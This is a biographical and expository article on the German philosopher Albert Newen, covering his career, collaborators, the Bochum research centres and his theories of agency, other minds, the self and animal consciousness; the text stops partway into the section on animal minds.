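# Albert Newen: career, collaborators and the route to writing on artificial agents

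## Training in Bonn and early posts, to 2007

Albert Newen (born 1964) is a German philosopher of mind and language and, since 2007, a professor at Ruhr University Bochum. He writes mostly about how people and other animals perceive and remember, how they understand one another, and what it takes to have a sense of oneself. A smaller group of his texts and interviews concerns artificial intelligence (AI). Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *News* page lists an August 2018 newspaper article on whether AI endangers humanity, a Swiss radio conversation on autonomous weapons, and a press release on the trustworthiness of AI systems. The press release concerns a paper in which Newen, Carina Newen and Emmanuel Müller propose six dimensions for comparing how far systems such as ChatGPT or autonomous cars deserve trust. The paper's abstract appears on PhilPeople's *Albert Newen* page.

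Philosophy of mind is the study of what thoughts, feelings, perception and consciousness are and how they relate to brain, body and surroundings. One of its basic notions is the mental representation, an inner state that stands for something and can help to cause behaviour. For example, someone's belief that there is milk in the fridge can get her to walk there, even if the milk ran out yesterday. According to the International Graduate School of Neuroscience's *Prof. Dr. Albert Newen*, Newen's research group works on the assumption that one can describe all mental phenomena in terms of such representations and that these often trigger behaviour. The assumption does not refer to neurons, and the group holds that its framework also allows the study of mental abilities in robots.

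### Degrees and posts

An academic career in Germany traditionally has two qualifying stages before a permanent post. The first is the doctorate. The second is the habilitation, a further major piece of work that candidates produce during some years of temporary research and teaching, and that earns them the right to teach a subject independently. They still need a university to appoint them to a chair, which is a full professorship with its own staff, and those without one usually carry the title Privatdozent. The process can take many years. Andreas Bartels, a Bonn philosopher with whom Newen later wrote about animal minds, submitted his doctoral thesis in 1984 and completed his habilitation in 1992, according to the Center for Philosophy of Science's *Andreas Bartels*.

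Newen earned his doctorate at the University of Bonn and did research in Tübingen, Bonn, Bremen and Oxford, according to RUB Research School's profile *Prof. Dr. Alfred Newen*, which misstates his first name. The profile does not give the title or year of his thesis, his supervisor, or the date of his habilitation. Neither do the library records, VIAF's *Newen, Albert, 1964-* and RelBib's *Newen, Albert 1964-*.

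The conference listings in Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Archive of Workshops* give Newen's title as "Dr." in March 1994 and July 1999, "Priv.-Doz." in April 2003 and "Prof." in March 2004. If each entry gives the title he held at the time, he had his doctorate by the age of about thirty and probably completed his habilitation between the summer of 1999 and the spring of 2003.

### How "that" picks out an object

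His first publications were in the philosophy of language and logic. The earliest of his works listed in Philosophie.ch's *Albert Newen* is a 1991 article on the ontology of Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Tractatus*, its account of what exists. Wittgenstein held that the world consists of facts, and that facts are combinations of simple objects, but he gave no example of a simple object. Interpreters have argued ever since about what these objects could be, and in particular whether they include properties and relations. According to its title, Newen's article offers both an interpretation and a reconstruction.

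"How to Fix the Reference of 'that' in Demonstrative Utterances" appeared in 1994 and is about what determines which object a speaker refers to with "that". If two cups stand on a table and someone says "That is mine," the word's dictionary meaning is the same whichever cup she means, so something else has to settle which one she is talking about. Pointing may not be enough, because a line from her fingertip runs through the cup, its handle, a stain on the cloth and the window behind. Perhaps her intention settles it, and she is talking about whatever she has in mind.

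The American philosopher David Kaplan devised a well-known case that poses a problem for this. A man points over his shoulder, without looking, at the spot where a portrait of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap has always hung, and says that it is a picture of one of the greatest philosophers of the century. Unknown to him, somebody has replaced it with a portrait of the American politician Spiro Agnew. The man had Carnap's picture in mind, yet he seems to have said something false about Agnew's, which suggests that the gesture determines what he was talking about. But the gesture alone cannot explain why he was talking about the picture and not about the frame or the wallpaper, so a theory of "that" has to include both the speaker's intention and the gesture, and specify which takes priority when they pick out different things.

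There is a further difficulty, and it concerns the theory of meaning that Newen kept returning to in the 1990s. The German logician Gottlob Frege (1848–1925) distinguished what an expression refers to from its sense, the way in which it presents that thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but they present it differently, and so it can be news to someone that they are the same. The sense of a whole sentence is, for Frege, a thought. The American philosopher John Perry objected that words like "today" do not fit this scheme. A German-language text on Fregean semantics, *Referenz Sinn und Bedeutung in einer Neo Fregesemantik*, sets the objection out in steps:

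- Suppose "Today the weather is fine" is true on one day and false on another. The two utterances must then express different thoughts, so "today" must have a different sense on each day.
- On Frege's theory a sense is closely tied to a description that fits one thing only, in this case one particular day.
- But no description can serve as the sense of "today".

The reason for the last step is that a person can accept any such description without realising that it fits the present day. Someone who has lost track of the date may be sure that the third of May is fine and have no opinion about today. Defenders of Frege usually give up the second step. They say that a sense can be a way of thinking about a thing that no description captures, such as keeping an eye on it or living through the day in question. Philosophers dispute whether this defends Frege's view or replaces it with a different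 one.

Newen worked on words that refer to particular things for most of the 1990s. In March 1994, he, Wolfgang Künne and Martin Anduschus ran a meeting of linguists and philosophers in Bielefeld on direct reference and indexicals, which are words such as "I", "here" and "today" whose reference shifts with the context. The three organisers published a book in 1997. In October 1998, Newen, Rainer Stuhlmann-Laeisz and Ulrich Nortmann held a four-day conference on Frege in Bonn, funded by the German Research Foundation (DFG) and company donations. They then edited *Building on Frege* (2001), which grew out of the conference. Newen's chapter deals with Fregean senses and singular terms, the expressions that stand for a single thing. VIAF also lists a book by him on singular terms, *Kontext, Referenz und Bedeutung* ("Context, Reference and Meaning"). The title of another paper, from a 1997 congress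 in Munich, describes reference as both a normative and a causal relation. This would mean that a word refers to its object partly through rules for using the word correctly and partly through a causal link with the object.

### From the word "I" to the brain

Of all the indexicals, "I" leads most directly from the philosophy of language to questions about the self. A man who sees himself in a mirror may believe that the person in the mirror has a torn coat without believing "I have a torn coat". Only the second belief will make him check his sleeve. Explaining the difference requires saying something about what it is to think of oneself as oneself. The title of Newen's chapter in the 1997 volume, "The Logic of Indexical Attitudes and the Metaphysics of the Self", names both subjects.

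In May 1998, five months before the Frege conference, Newen had already organised a meeting in Bonn on the self and its neurobiological basis with Kai Vogeley, then a psychiatrist at the Bonn university hospital. The Volkswagen Foundation and the medical faculty each paid half. This is the earliest event that Ruhr-Universität Bochum lists for the two of them. In 1999, Newen and Rimas Cuplinskas ran a conference on self-consciousness in Bonn.

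The collaboration soon produced an experiment, published in the journal *NeuroImage* with Newen as the third of ten authors. In *Mind Reading*, Vogeley, Bussfeld and colleagues (2001) asked whether people use the same brain mechanisms to take their own perspective as they use to model someone else's mind. The study crossed two factors, whether a task required modelling another person's mental states, an ability psychologists call theory of mind, and whether it required taking the participant's own point of view. This gave four kinds of task, which required neither, only the first, only the second, or both. The researchers could then estimate the effect of each factor separately and look for an interaction, meaning brain activity that the sum of the two effects does not explain.

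In *Mind Reading*, 42 healthy volunteers first did the tasks outside the scanner. They used first-person and third-person pronouns correctly in their answers, which the researchers took as a sign that the material put people into two different states of mind. The team then scanned eight healthy right-handed men with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which measures neural activity indirectly by tracking changes in blood oxygen.

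| Effect | Where activity increased |
|---|---|
| Modelling another mind | Anterior cingulate cortex; left temporopolar cortex |
| Taking one's own perspective | Anterior cingulate cortex; right temporoparietal junction |
| Interaction of the two | Right prefrontal cortex |

The team concluded that the two abilities depend at least in part on distinct brain regions, although the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, was active in both. An old idea about other minds holds that we understand people by using our own mind as a model of theirs. If we relied only on that method, one would expect the two patterns of brain activity to overlap more than they did. But eight men are a very small sample, and a difference in location does not show what each region was doing. The study is better evidence that researchers can test questions about the first person experimentally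 than it is for any particular account of which brain regions underlie the self.

### Causes, concepts and responsibility

Anyone who explains behaviour by mental states must explain how such states can cause anything. Suppose a woman decides to raise her arm, and it goes up. If events in her brain and muscles were already enough to raise it, the decision seems to have nothing left to do. One answer is epiphenomenalism, the view that the decision accompanies the movement but has no effect on it. Another is overdetermination, the view that the movement has two complete causes, as when a man dies of two bullets, either of which would have killed him. Neither is attractive, and Newen and Cuplinskas rejected both in the title of their 2002 paper, "Mental Causation: A Real Phenomenon in a Physicalistic World Without Epiphenomenalism or Overdetermination". (Philosophie.ch gives Joachim Horvath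 as the co-author; the fellowship record below gives Cuplinskas.) Newen's later research programme treats representations as causes of behaviour, and explanations of that kind would be empty if epiphenomenalism were true.

From September 2002 to April 2003 Newen was a fellow of the Hanse-Wissenschaftskolleg, an institute for advanced study in Delmenhorst, with Tübingen as his home university. Delmenhorst is next to Bremen, so this may well be the Bremen stay in his university profile. His project, according to Hanse-IAS's *Prof. Dr. Albert Newen*, was on the neural basis of personal self-reference. The fellowship ended with a conference at the institute, again with Vogeley, on the neural correlates of self-consciousness. Newen and Vogeley also published "Self-Representation: Searching for a Neural Signature of Self-Consciousness" in 2003. Dorothée Legrand opposed it in the same volume of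 the journal, in "How Not to Find the Neural Signature of Self-Consciousness", and Newen and Vogeley published a two-page answer there.

A larger project on self-consciousness and concept formation dates from the same year. Ruhr-Universität Bochum describes it as a joint effort of philosophers in Tübingen and neuroscientists around Vogeley. By self-consciousness the group meant consciousness of one's own desires and beliefs, as distinct from self-esteem. They argued that it is important because it is necessary for responsible action. Only someone who is conscious of her desires and beliefs, and of the actions that result from them, can consciously influence what she does. The weak point is the move from conscious influence to responsibility. We blame a driver who forgets to check the mirror, although he was not aware of forgetting anything. A defender of the argument would have to say that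 he could have been aware of it, or that negligence is a special case.

The philosophers planned to build their theory on findings about infants and about disorders of self-consciousness, among which the group named autism and schizophrenia, and then to use the theory to guide new research on both conditions. The topic is far from the analysis of "that", but it still involves the question of how a thought refers to its object, which in this case is the thinker.

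### The move to Bochum

The next project, *Wissen und Können* ("Knowledge and Ability"), dates from 2005 and brought together Newen, Vogeley, Bartels, Stuhlmann-Laeisz and the psychologist Mark May. It opposed the view that knowledge is sentence-like and that abilities merely put it to use. The group's main example was navigation. A person can steer through a crowded pedestrian zone without concepts for what she is avoiding. On the group's account, she needs concepts to find her way by landmarks and knowledge proper to read a map. The group planned to explain these differences by different kinds of mental representation and to define concepts without reference to language, which would allow a creature that cannot speak to have them.

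The project list places Newen in Bochum for this work, but RUB Research School dates his professorship there to 2007. The later date is almost certainly right. The programme of a conference on mental causation in October 2005 still lists him at Tübingen, and the project list may show where the participants worked when it was last edited. His assistants' careers also support the later date. Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Curriculum Vitae* of the philosopher Tobias Schlicht places Newen's self-consciousness project at both Bochum and Tübingen between 2006 and 2009, as one would expect if it moved with him partway through. Gottfried Vosgerau, who had organised a conference on self-knowledge with Newen in 2004, became a postdoctoral researcher under him at Bochum in 2007, according to Heinrich-Heine-Universität Düsseldorf.

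## The Bochum chair, its research groups and the edited books

Newen came to Bochum from Tübingen in 2007 and became a full professor in 2010, according to the editors' biographies for Newen, Gallagher and de Bruin's *The Oxford Handbook of 4E Cognition* (2020). He holds the chair in philosophy of mind at the Institute of Philosophy II. (The same biography places his doctorate in Bielefeld in 1994, whereas RUB Research School gives Bonn. Editors normally supply their own biographies, and the Research School's profile also gets his first name wrong, so Bielefeld may well be right.)

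Outside grants have paid for much of the research around the chair. Ruhr-Universität Bochum lists a project on understanding other minds, which the federal research ministry funded with about one million euros (2008–2010). It also lists later projects on social understanding across cultures, automatic thought and action, memory and the self, and interaction with intelligent systems, the last as part of the INTERACT! network. According to the International Graduate School of Neuroscience, the group bases its theories on findings from psychology, psychiatry and neuroscience, then designs experiments that could support the theories or show that they need to change.

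The Fritz Thyssen Foundation funded a project on animal rationality from 2014 to 2016. The researchers had to clarify what it means to be rational, to have a belief or to draw an inference. They also had to find criteria that can be tested in a creature without language, and to search studies of animal behaviour for species that meet them. They held that these tasks can't simply be done in order, because the findings may show that the original concept was too narrow. For example, if a crow bends a wire into a hook to fetch food, a philosopher who thinks inference requires sentences must either deny that the crow inferred anything or relax that requirement. The method needs an independent reason for each such change, because otherwise one could keep loosening a concept until a favoured animal qualifies.

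### The two centres

Ruhr University Bochum opened a Center for Mind, Brain and Cognitive Evolution on 14 July 2011. The university's *Opening of the Center for Mind, Brain and Cognitive Evolution* (2011) lists Newen, Martin Brüne, Onur Güntürkün and Magdalena Sauvage as the centre's organisers. The centre was a platform for cooperation between existing departments. According to the university, the plan was to approach the same topic through philosophical analysis, physiology and the study of behaviour, including computer models and comparisons between species. On memory, for instance, a philosopher might ask what separates remembering from imagining, while a biologist looks for something like remembering in birds.

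The centre also supported a two-year master's programme in cognitive science, taught in English, which began in October 2012. Ruhr University Bochum's *MSc in Cognitive Science at Ruhr-University Bochum* (2012) lists 19 core faculty members and outlines student training in statistics, logic, behavioural studies, computational modelling and brain imaging.

More recent pages refer to a Center for Mind & Cognition, which is almost certainly the older centre's successor rather than a separate body. The older centre's website still listed talks under the old name in May 2018. A year later, Ruhr University Bochum's *Archive of lectures and workshops*, on the same website, listed the Center for Mind & Cognition as the organiser of a talk. Newen and Güntürkün were active in both centres, which have nearly the same purpose. Sabrina Coninx, who worked on the new centre's organisation, calls it "newly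 founded", so the change was probably more than a new name.

The newer centre, the Center for Mind & Cognition, covers a wider range of subjects. Its *Call for Fellowships 2019/2020* adds engineering, law and educational research to the older list, and the professors it names include Stefan Magen, for legal philosophy, and Nikol Rummel, whose fellowship concerned learning environments. The centre offered eight fellowships that year, lasting two weeks to two months, on topics from animal cognition to early childhood. One was for a researcher to test AI tools in social settings such as classrooms, and applicants were to write to Rummel and Newen.

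Some of the regular events are older than either centre. Newen started the Rudolf Carnap Lectures in 2007 and has usually organised them with Tobias Schlicht, a Bochum philosopher of consciousness. A guest gives several lectures over a few days. Ruhr University Bochum's list of guests includes David Chalmers, Daniel Dennett, Patricia Churchland and John Perry, whose objection to Frege came up in Newen's early work. In 2018 Thomas Metzinger devoted one of his four lectures to the legal and ethical questions that virtual reality and AI raise. Other researchers can also take part. For the 2025 lectures by Peter Carruthers, the Center for Mind & Cognition's *Rudolf-Carnap Lectures 2025 & Call for Papers* invited anonymised papers on topics from his work.

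The workshops with Rutgers University in New Jersey began in October 2016, while the Rutgers philosophers Frances Egan and Robert Matthews were staying in Bochum. Ruhr-Universität Bochum lists seven of these workshops up to 2024. The one in June 2023 took place a few days after a workshop on consciousness in humans, animals and artificial systems.

### Guests and their awards

Germany's Alexander von Humboldt Foundation pays for established researchers from abroad to work with a German host, and its awards funded visits by several of Newen's closest guests.

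| Guest | Award | Time in Bochum | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colin Allen | Humboldt Research Award | 2010–2011 | Animal cognition |
| Shaun Gallagher | Anneliese Maier Research Award | From 2012 | Embodiment, self and social understanding |
| Hans-Johann Glock | Humboldt Research Award | 2014–2015 | Language, mind and animal cognition |
| Edouard Machery | Humboldt Research Award | 2017, 2019 | Concepts and animal cognition |
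| Bence Nanay | Friedrich Wilhelm Bessel Research Award | 2017, 2019 | Perception |

Gallagher, an American philosopher who works on the body and the self, probably had the most influence. He gave the first Carnap Lectures in 2007 and spoke at the opening of the centre in 2011. His award funded work with Newen's centre. It was worth 250,000 euros over five years, and he was one of seven winners from 90 nominees, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *€250,000 award for researchers in the humanities and social sciences*. He later edited the Oxford handbook with Newen.

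Machery came from Pittsburgh to plan empirical research with Newen on concepts and animal minds. Ruhr University Bochum's *Edouard Machery* adds that the work was meant to support Bochum's experimental philosophy group, Germany's first, which started in 2014. Experimental philosophers survey people to test claims about what "we" would say. If a philosopher claims that nobody would count a lucky guess as knowledge, researchers describe such a guess to a few hundred volunteers and ask whether it is knowledge.

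Nanay, from Antwerp, first visited in April 2014 on a fellowship from the centre, and returned to work on a general account of perception. The chair's home page calls his later award a Humboldt Research Award, but Ruhr University Bochum's *Bence Nanay* names the Bessel award, which the foundation gives to researchers earlier in their careers. The Bessel award is more likely, since he finished his doctorate in 2006.

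### Situated cognition

The largest of the groups is the Research Training Group "Situated Cognition", a doctoral programme that Bochum has run with the University of Osnabrück since 2017. Newen is its spokesperson, and Achim Stephan, a philosopher and cognitive scientist in Osnabrück, is his deputy. The DFG, which lists the group as GRK 2185, provided about three million euros for the first four and a half years. The money paid for twelve doctoral students and one postdoctoral researcher. Each student was to have two supervisors, one in each city. Ruhr-Universität Bochum gives the programme's dates as 2017 to 2026, so the DFG presumably renewed the grant.

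Its central claim is that brain activity alone is not enough to describe people's mental abilities, because many also depend on the rest of the body, on objects and on other people. In the project description, Newen gave the examples of facial muscles, which help determine how a person feels, and memory. He said he sometimes remembers things in one room that he cannot remember elsewhere, or that "my memory is only possible together with a calendar".

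The evidence for the first example is mixed. In a well-known experiment, people who held a pen between their teeth, which forces something like a smile, found cartoons funnier. Seventeen laboratories repeated the experiment in 2016 and together found no such effect. A large international study in 2022 found that people felt somewhat happier when they copied a smiling face, but its results for the pen were inconclusive. Facial expressions may well influence feelings, but probably only slightly.

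The calendar is a better example, but it covers two different cases. Suppose a man made a dentist's appointment three weeks ago, wrote it down and has not thought of it since. This morning he sees the dentist's name in his calendar. The name may remind him of the phone call and his promise to bring some old X-rays, which he never wrote down. In that case the calendar was a cue for something his brain had stored. Or he may remember nothing, but trust the entry and go. Then the appointment was stored only on paper, and he would have missed it if he had lost the calendar. In both cases a description of his brain alone leaves out part of why he got to the dentist, but only in the second is it tempting to say that the calendar was part of his memory.

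### The four Es

That temptation is at the centre of a debate that Newen helped to organise as an editor. *The Oxford Handbook of 4E Cognition*, which he edited with Gallagher and Leon de Bruin, a former postdoctoral researcher at Bochum, came out in 2018. The four Es are:

- **Embodied:** cognition depends on the body outside the brain, as when a person's face affects his mood.
- **Embedded:** cognition relies on the surroundings for support but does not include them. The calendar as a cue is an example.
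- **Extended:** things outside the body can be parts of a cognitive process. On this view the calendar as a store belongs to the man's memory.
- **Enacted:** cognition consists in, or depends on, active engagement with the world. Someone learns the shape of a cup by turning it in her hands, and the turning is part of perceiving it.

These four views conflict in places, so they do not form a single theory. To call a calendar "embedded" is to say that it merely supports memory, which denies the "extended" view that it is part of memory. Newen's group also assumes mental representations, while Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, who wrote the chapter "Going Radical", hold that the most basic forms of cognition do without them.

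In their introduction, the editors contrast the programme with an older picture, in which perception supplies the input, the brain computes with inner representations, and action is the output. They then sort the newer claims by whether the process outside the brain takes place in the rest of the body or beyond it, and by whether cognition merely depends on that process (the weak claim) or partly consists of it (the strong claim). Most people would accept many of the weak claims, such as that a calendar aids cognition.

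Much of the resistance to the strong claim comes from Kenneth Aizawa, who was a guest in Bochum in 2012. He and Frederick Adams argue that its defenders confuse the causes of a process with its parts. An object can interact closely with a process in the brain without being part of that process. A thermostat responds constantly to the air in a room, but the air is not part of the thermostat. Likewise, needing a calendar to remember would not make the calendar part of memory, since memory is also impossible without oxygen. They add that thoughts have meaning in their own right, whereas ink on paper has meaning only because people agree on how to read it.

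Defenders reply that they argue from function, not from interaction alone. Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who made the extended mind idea famous in 1998, imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything in a notebook that he always carries and trusts. The notebook guides what he does, as stored beliefs guide other people. If we would count such a store as memory inside the head, they say, we should not refuse merely because it is outside. Oxygen fails this test because it does not carry the information Otto uses.

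The reply answers the charge of a simple fallacy, but it depends on how similar the two functions have to be. Another critic, Robert Rupert, whom Ruhr University Bochum's *Visiting Fellows* lists for June 2016, has pointed out that human memory has many peculiarities that notebooks lack. For instance, people remember words better when they have produced them themselves, and learning a new list can interfere with memory of an old one. Rupert thinks the embedded view explains the same facts with less change to existing theory. He seems to be right about most everyday uses of a calendar. We look at it now and then, and we can describe its role adequately without calling it part of the mind. Otto's case is harder to dismiss, but the Research Training Group's central claim is safe either way, because it requires only that a description of the brain leaves something out.

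An agreed definition of "cognitive" would help to settle the matter, but there isn't one. Newen's paper on the question, "What are Cognitive Processes? An Example-Based Approach" (2017), starts from examples, as its subtitle indicates, which avoids the need to find one property that all cognitive processes share. With this approach, unusual cases like Otto's notebook will probably stay disputed, because they resemble the clear examples in some ways but not in others.

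According to Oxford University Press, the handbook has 48 chapters in ten parts, and eight of the parts end with a critical note on the chapters before it. Aizawa's note is titled "So, What Again is 4E Cognition?", and the title of Stephan's note on emotion begins "3Es are Sufficient". Newen wrote a chapter on understanding other people, his old collaborator Kai Vogeley wrote one on psychiatric disorders, and Matěj Hoffmann and Rolf Pfeifer wrote one on using robots to study embodied cognition. The paperback, published in July 2020, has the same 48 chapters.

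A later introduction to embodied cognition, *What Is Embodied Cognition (EC)?*, calls 4E perhaps the most influential attempt to define the field and cites the handbook among its sources. The dispute continues, and the University of Kassel's *Alle News* lists a 2026 paper by Mark-Oliver Casper on the "motley crew" argument, the objection that brains and tools such as notebooks have too little in common for one science to cover them.

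### The yearbook and the journal

Newen and the philosopher Uwe Meixner edited the yearbook *Logical Analysis and History of Philosophy*, which applies modern logic to older texts. Writing out a medieval proof in logical notation, for example, can reveal a premise that the author needed but never stated. The method can also mislead if the notation introduces distinctions that the author did not have. The yearbook is closer to Newen's work on Frege than to his laboratory collaborations. He and Meixner also edited a German volume on the history of the philosophy of mind.

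*Philosophy and the Mind Sciences* is an open-access journal covering the overlap between philosophy, psychology and neuroscience. It has no subscription income, so its editing and technical upkeep need other funding. The DFG entry *Professor Dr. Albert Newen* lists him as an applicant for a grant to firmly establish the journal, and for an earlier publication grant to the yearbook. The entry does not show whether he also chose the journal's papers.

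## Theories of agency, other minds and consciousness

From 2008 on, Newen and his co-authors have usually taken mental abilities that other people explain by a single mechanism and broken each down into several features, any of which may be weak or missing in a given case. Philosophers have often tried instead to define a mental ability by the one thing all its cases share. The multi-feature approach fits some of Newen and his co-authors' theories much better than others. Several of the theories also depend on a division between a quick, automatic level and a more reflective one.

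### The sense of agency

The sense of agency is the experience of being the one who brings about an action. People rarely notice it until it fails, as it does in some patients with schizophrenia who say somebody else is moving their arm. Newen, Gottfried Vosgerau and the neurologist Matthis Synofzik published a theory of it in "Beyond the Comparator Model" (2008).

The comparator model, which the psychologist Chris Frith and others had built on earlier work about the control of movement, explains the experience in four steps:

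1. The brain sends a command to the muscles and keeps a copy of it.
2. From the copy, it predicts what the person will see and feel if the movement goes to plan.
3. It compares the prediction with the signals that arrive from the senses.
4. If they match, the person experiences the movement as her own. If they don't, she experiences it as something that happened to her.

Synofzik, Vosgerau and Newen argued that "sense of agency" covers both a feeling and a judgement, and that the comparator model explains neither. The feeling of agency arises automatically and requires no concepts. The judgement of agency is a belief about who acted, and it can draw on anything a person knows, such as that nobody else is in the room.

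Some of the evidence comes from a later paper without Newen, *The experience of agency* (Synofzik, Vosgerau and Voss, 2013). In one experiment it describes, participants kept their arms still while another person's hands appeared where their own would normally be. When they heard each instruction in advance, they felt a good deal of agency over the hands' movements. Their brains had most likely sent no command, so there was no copy from which to make a detailed prediction.

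The three authors' own account has two steps. First, the brain weighs several indicators of agency against one another to produce a feeling of agency. Then the person interprets that feeling in light of her beliefs and the situation, and forms a judgement. The 2013 paper adds that the brain gives more weight to more reliable indicators, a rule taken from research on how people perceive objects.

Suppose a woman moves a computer mouse and the cursor follows a third of a second late. On a simple version of the comparator model, the cursor's movement doesn't match her prediction, so she should experience it as caused by something else. On the two-step account, her motor signals are evidence that she moved the cursor, and the lag is evidence against it. To use invented numbers on a scale from 0 (no feeling of agency) to 1 (a full feeling of agency), suppose the motor signals alone would give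 0.9 and the sight of the cursor alone 0.3. If vision is three times as reliable as the motor signals, the weighted average is (1 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.3) ÷ 4 = 0.45. If the screen is dim and the reliabilities are reversed, the average is (3 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.3) ÷ 4 = 0.75, so the same lag reduces her feeling of agency less.

Her judgement may still go either way. If she knows that the computer is slow, she will say that she moved the cursor, whatever she feels. If an experimenter has told her that a stranger controls it half the time, she may well say at 0.45 that she did not move it.

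*Judgments of agency are affected by sensory noise without recruiting metacognitive processing* reports an experiment of roughly this kind. Participants saw a virtual hand that moved in time with their own or after a delay, sometimes in poor light, and judged how much agency they had. The lighting affected their judgments. But the comparator model also predicts this effect, because a mismatch is harder to detect in poor light, so the result does not favour the two-step account.

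The philosopher Glenn Carruthers (not the Peter Carruthers who lectured in Bochum) defended the comparator model, arguing in 2009 and 2012 that a version of it explains the feeling of agency well. A comparison can, after all, yield a degree of mismatch instead of a yes or no. He also admitted, in a passage that Synofzik and colleagues quote, that the model would need very large changes to account for priming experiments, in which a word or sound presented beforehand alters how much agency people feel.

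Christensen and Grunbaum (2018), in *Sense of Agency for Movements*, reject the model in favour of a simpler account rather than a longer list of factors. On their account, a motor signal is enough to explain the sense of agency for one's own movements. They object that the standard experiments instead study agency over events in the environment. For example, someone may doubt that she controls the cursor without doubting that she moved her hand.

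The weighting account seems most useful for schizophrenia. If a patient's motor predictions are imprecise, his brain should rely more on what he sees and perhaps on how the outcome makes him feel. Synofzik and colleagues suggest that this could explain why delusions of control tend to involve actions with emotional or moral significance and rarely trivial ones. The 2008 paper also applies the framework to thoughts that patients experience as someone else's, which the comparator model explains poorly.

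Adjustable weights could fit any result after the fact unless researchers say in advance which indicator will be unreliable. One study found, as the account predicts, that outside cues had more influence when a machine moved participants' fingers than when participants moved them themselves. But the study measured how close together in time people perceived a movement and its effect, and Synofzik and colleagues concede that this measure may track causation in general rather than agency.

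*The "sense of agency" and its underlying cognitive and neural mechanisms* (David, Newen and Vogeley, 2008) also recommends a model with several factors and levels. *I move, therefore I am*, a companion paper from the same year by Synofzik, Vosgerau and Newen, adds the ascription of moral responsibility as a third element alongside feeling and judgement. Such ascription was already a concern of Newen's 2003 project on self-consciousness.

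### Understanding other people

Newen developed his account of how we understand others in papers with Tobias Schlicht (2009) and Kai Vogeley (2011), and set it out most fully in his 2015 essay *Understanding Others*. He begins the essay by separating two questions that he thinks earlier theories ran together: how we find out what is going on in someone's mind at a given moment, and how we organise what we already know about people. He then argues that none of the main theories covers every case.

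| Theory | How we understand others | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Theory-theory | We apply general psychological rules, such as that people take a glass because they want a drink | A father sees his son take a glass. The boy only ever drinks from the bottle at home, so he must be practising a magic trick |
| Simulation theory | We imagine being in their position and project our own decision onto them | A miser would predict that nobody will buy an ice cream, unless he already knows that others are less mean than he is |
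| Direct perception | We see the emotion in a face or posture without inferring it | No face shows a wish to spend the summer in western Turkey with an elder brother |

Newen concludes that we understand other people in several ways, none of which is standard, and he calls this the multiplicity view. We simulate another person's mental states when that person is like us in the relevant ways, and infer them when something puzzles us. Often we simply see an emotion, such as fear. Much of the time we take part in a familiar exchange, such as a greeting at the coffee machine.

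His answer to the second question is the person model theory. A person model is a bundle of features that we remember as belonging to one individual or to a group, such as a sister or medical students. An implicit person model, called a person schema, includes things like a voice, a way of walking and the impression that someone is friendly. An explicit one, called a person image, includes features such as a name, a life story and known opinions. The two kinds can conflict. Newen's example is Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who believes he ought to hand over the escaped slave Jim but protects him when the chance comes. Huck's person image of Jim is of a slave whom the law forbids him to help, while his person schema is of a friend.

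Newen also uses the distinction to explain Capgras syndrome, in which a man may insist that an impostor has replaced his wife, even though he agrees that the woman looks, talks and behaves exactly like her. According to Newen, the man's image of his wife is intact, but his schema lacks the usual feeling of familiarity, and he invents the impostor to resolve the conflict. Psychologists had already explained the delusion by a missing sense of familiarity together with a failure of reasoning. Person models are therefore compatible with the standard explanation but not necessary to it.

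A brain-scanning study by Demis Hassabis and colleagues (2013) further supports the theory. Participants got to know four characters, each high or low in agreeableness and in extroversion, and then predicted what each would do. Activity in part of the medial prefrontal cortex differed reliably between characters, as one would expect if people keep a separate model of each individual. However, the characters varied in only two traits, so they were much simpler than a real person such as a sister.

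We can sometimes predict what people will do while knowing hardly anything about them. For example, we can predict what a stranger in a cafeteria queue will do next if we know how cafeterias work. Newen therefore adds situation models. In the essay, he cites the success of 1970s AI research that used "scripts", stored sequences of what normally happens in a place like a restaurant, as evidence that people use such models too.

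The essay appeared with a commentary by Lisa Quadt of the University of Mainz, *Multiplicity Needs Coherence* (2015). Quadt objects that Newen combines theories that cannot all be true. In theory-theory and simulation theory, mental states are hidden causes of behaviour, which we can only infer or represent, whereas in direct perception theory they are not hidden. She argues that someone who accepts all of these methods seems to accept contradictory views of what a mental state is.

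Newen (2015), in *A Multiplicity View for Social Cognition*, replies that one can adopt a method without the metaphysics its inventors attached to it. In his own view of emotions, fear of an aggressive dog is an integrated pattern that includes bodily arousal, a tendency to flee or freeze, a facial expression, a feeling, a thought about the dog, and the dog itself as the object of the fear. Because the expression is part of the fear and not merely an effect of it, we see some of the fear when we see a frightened face. Memory supplies the rest, much as it does when we recognise a house in a child's drawing even though the front door is missing.

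The reply answers the charge of contradiction, since emotions can have both visible and private parts. It is less clear whether the reply supports the claim that we perceive emotions *directly*. An actor can produce a facial expression without the feeling, and the observer's memory then fills in a feeling that isn't there, which looks much like a mistaken inference. Newen could answer that a stage set can fool us in the same way, and we don't conclude from this that we always infer houses rather than see them.

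The pattern view also limits the method these theories share. A person can be afraid while keeping a poker face, or without explicitly thinking about the dog they fear, but Newen holds that every emotional episode requires minimal bodily arousal and an object. He remains neutral on how many other mental phenomena are patterns of this kind.

### The self as a pattern

He did extend the idea to the self, in a 2018 article on what he and Shaun Gallagher call the pattern theory of self. According to Ruhr-Universität Bochum, Newen takes the self to be the human being, provided that she can represent herself and unify those representations into a self-model. That model typically includes bodily feelings, the senses of agency and ownership, a visual and cognitive perspective, unity over time, and social and normative features. The sense of agency, which was the subject of its own theory in 2008,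 is now one feature among several. A person can lose one of these features and keep others. A patient with a delusion of control may say that the arm is his but that someone else is moving it, so he keeps the sense of ownership and loses the sense of agency. A man with severe amnesia can lose much of his unity over time and still know that he is the one buttering the toast. A theory of this kind has to explain what makes a set of features the features of one self, and Newen's answer is that they belong to one living human body. This seems sensible, but it uses the body to explain some of what one might have expected the pattern to explain.

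### Animal minds

The clearest example of the method is "Profiles of Animal Consciousness" (2023), by Newen and the philosopher Leonard Dung. They separate the question of which species are conscious from that of how experience differs between conscious species. To answer the second question, they use ten dimensions, each linked to abilities that researchers can test. Some dimensions concern what an animal experiences, and others concern how it processes that experience, for instance by learning, reasoning or abstraction. The results make up a profile of the species.

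Jonathan Birch, Alexandra Schnell and Nicola Clayton had already proposed a simpler profile than Dung and Newen's in 2020, with five dimensions. The octopus is an example of how such a profile works.

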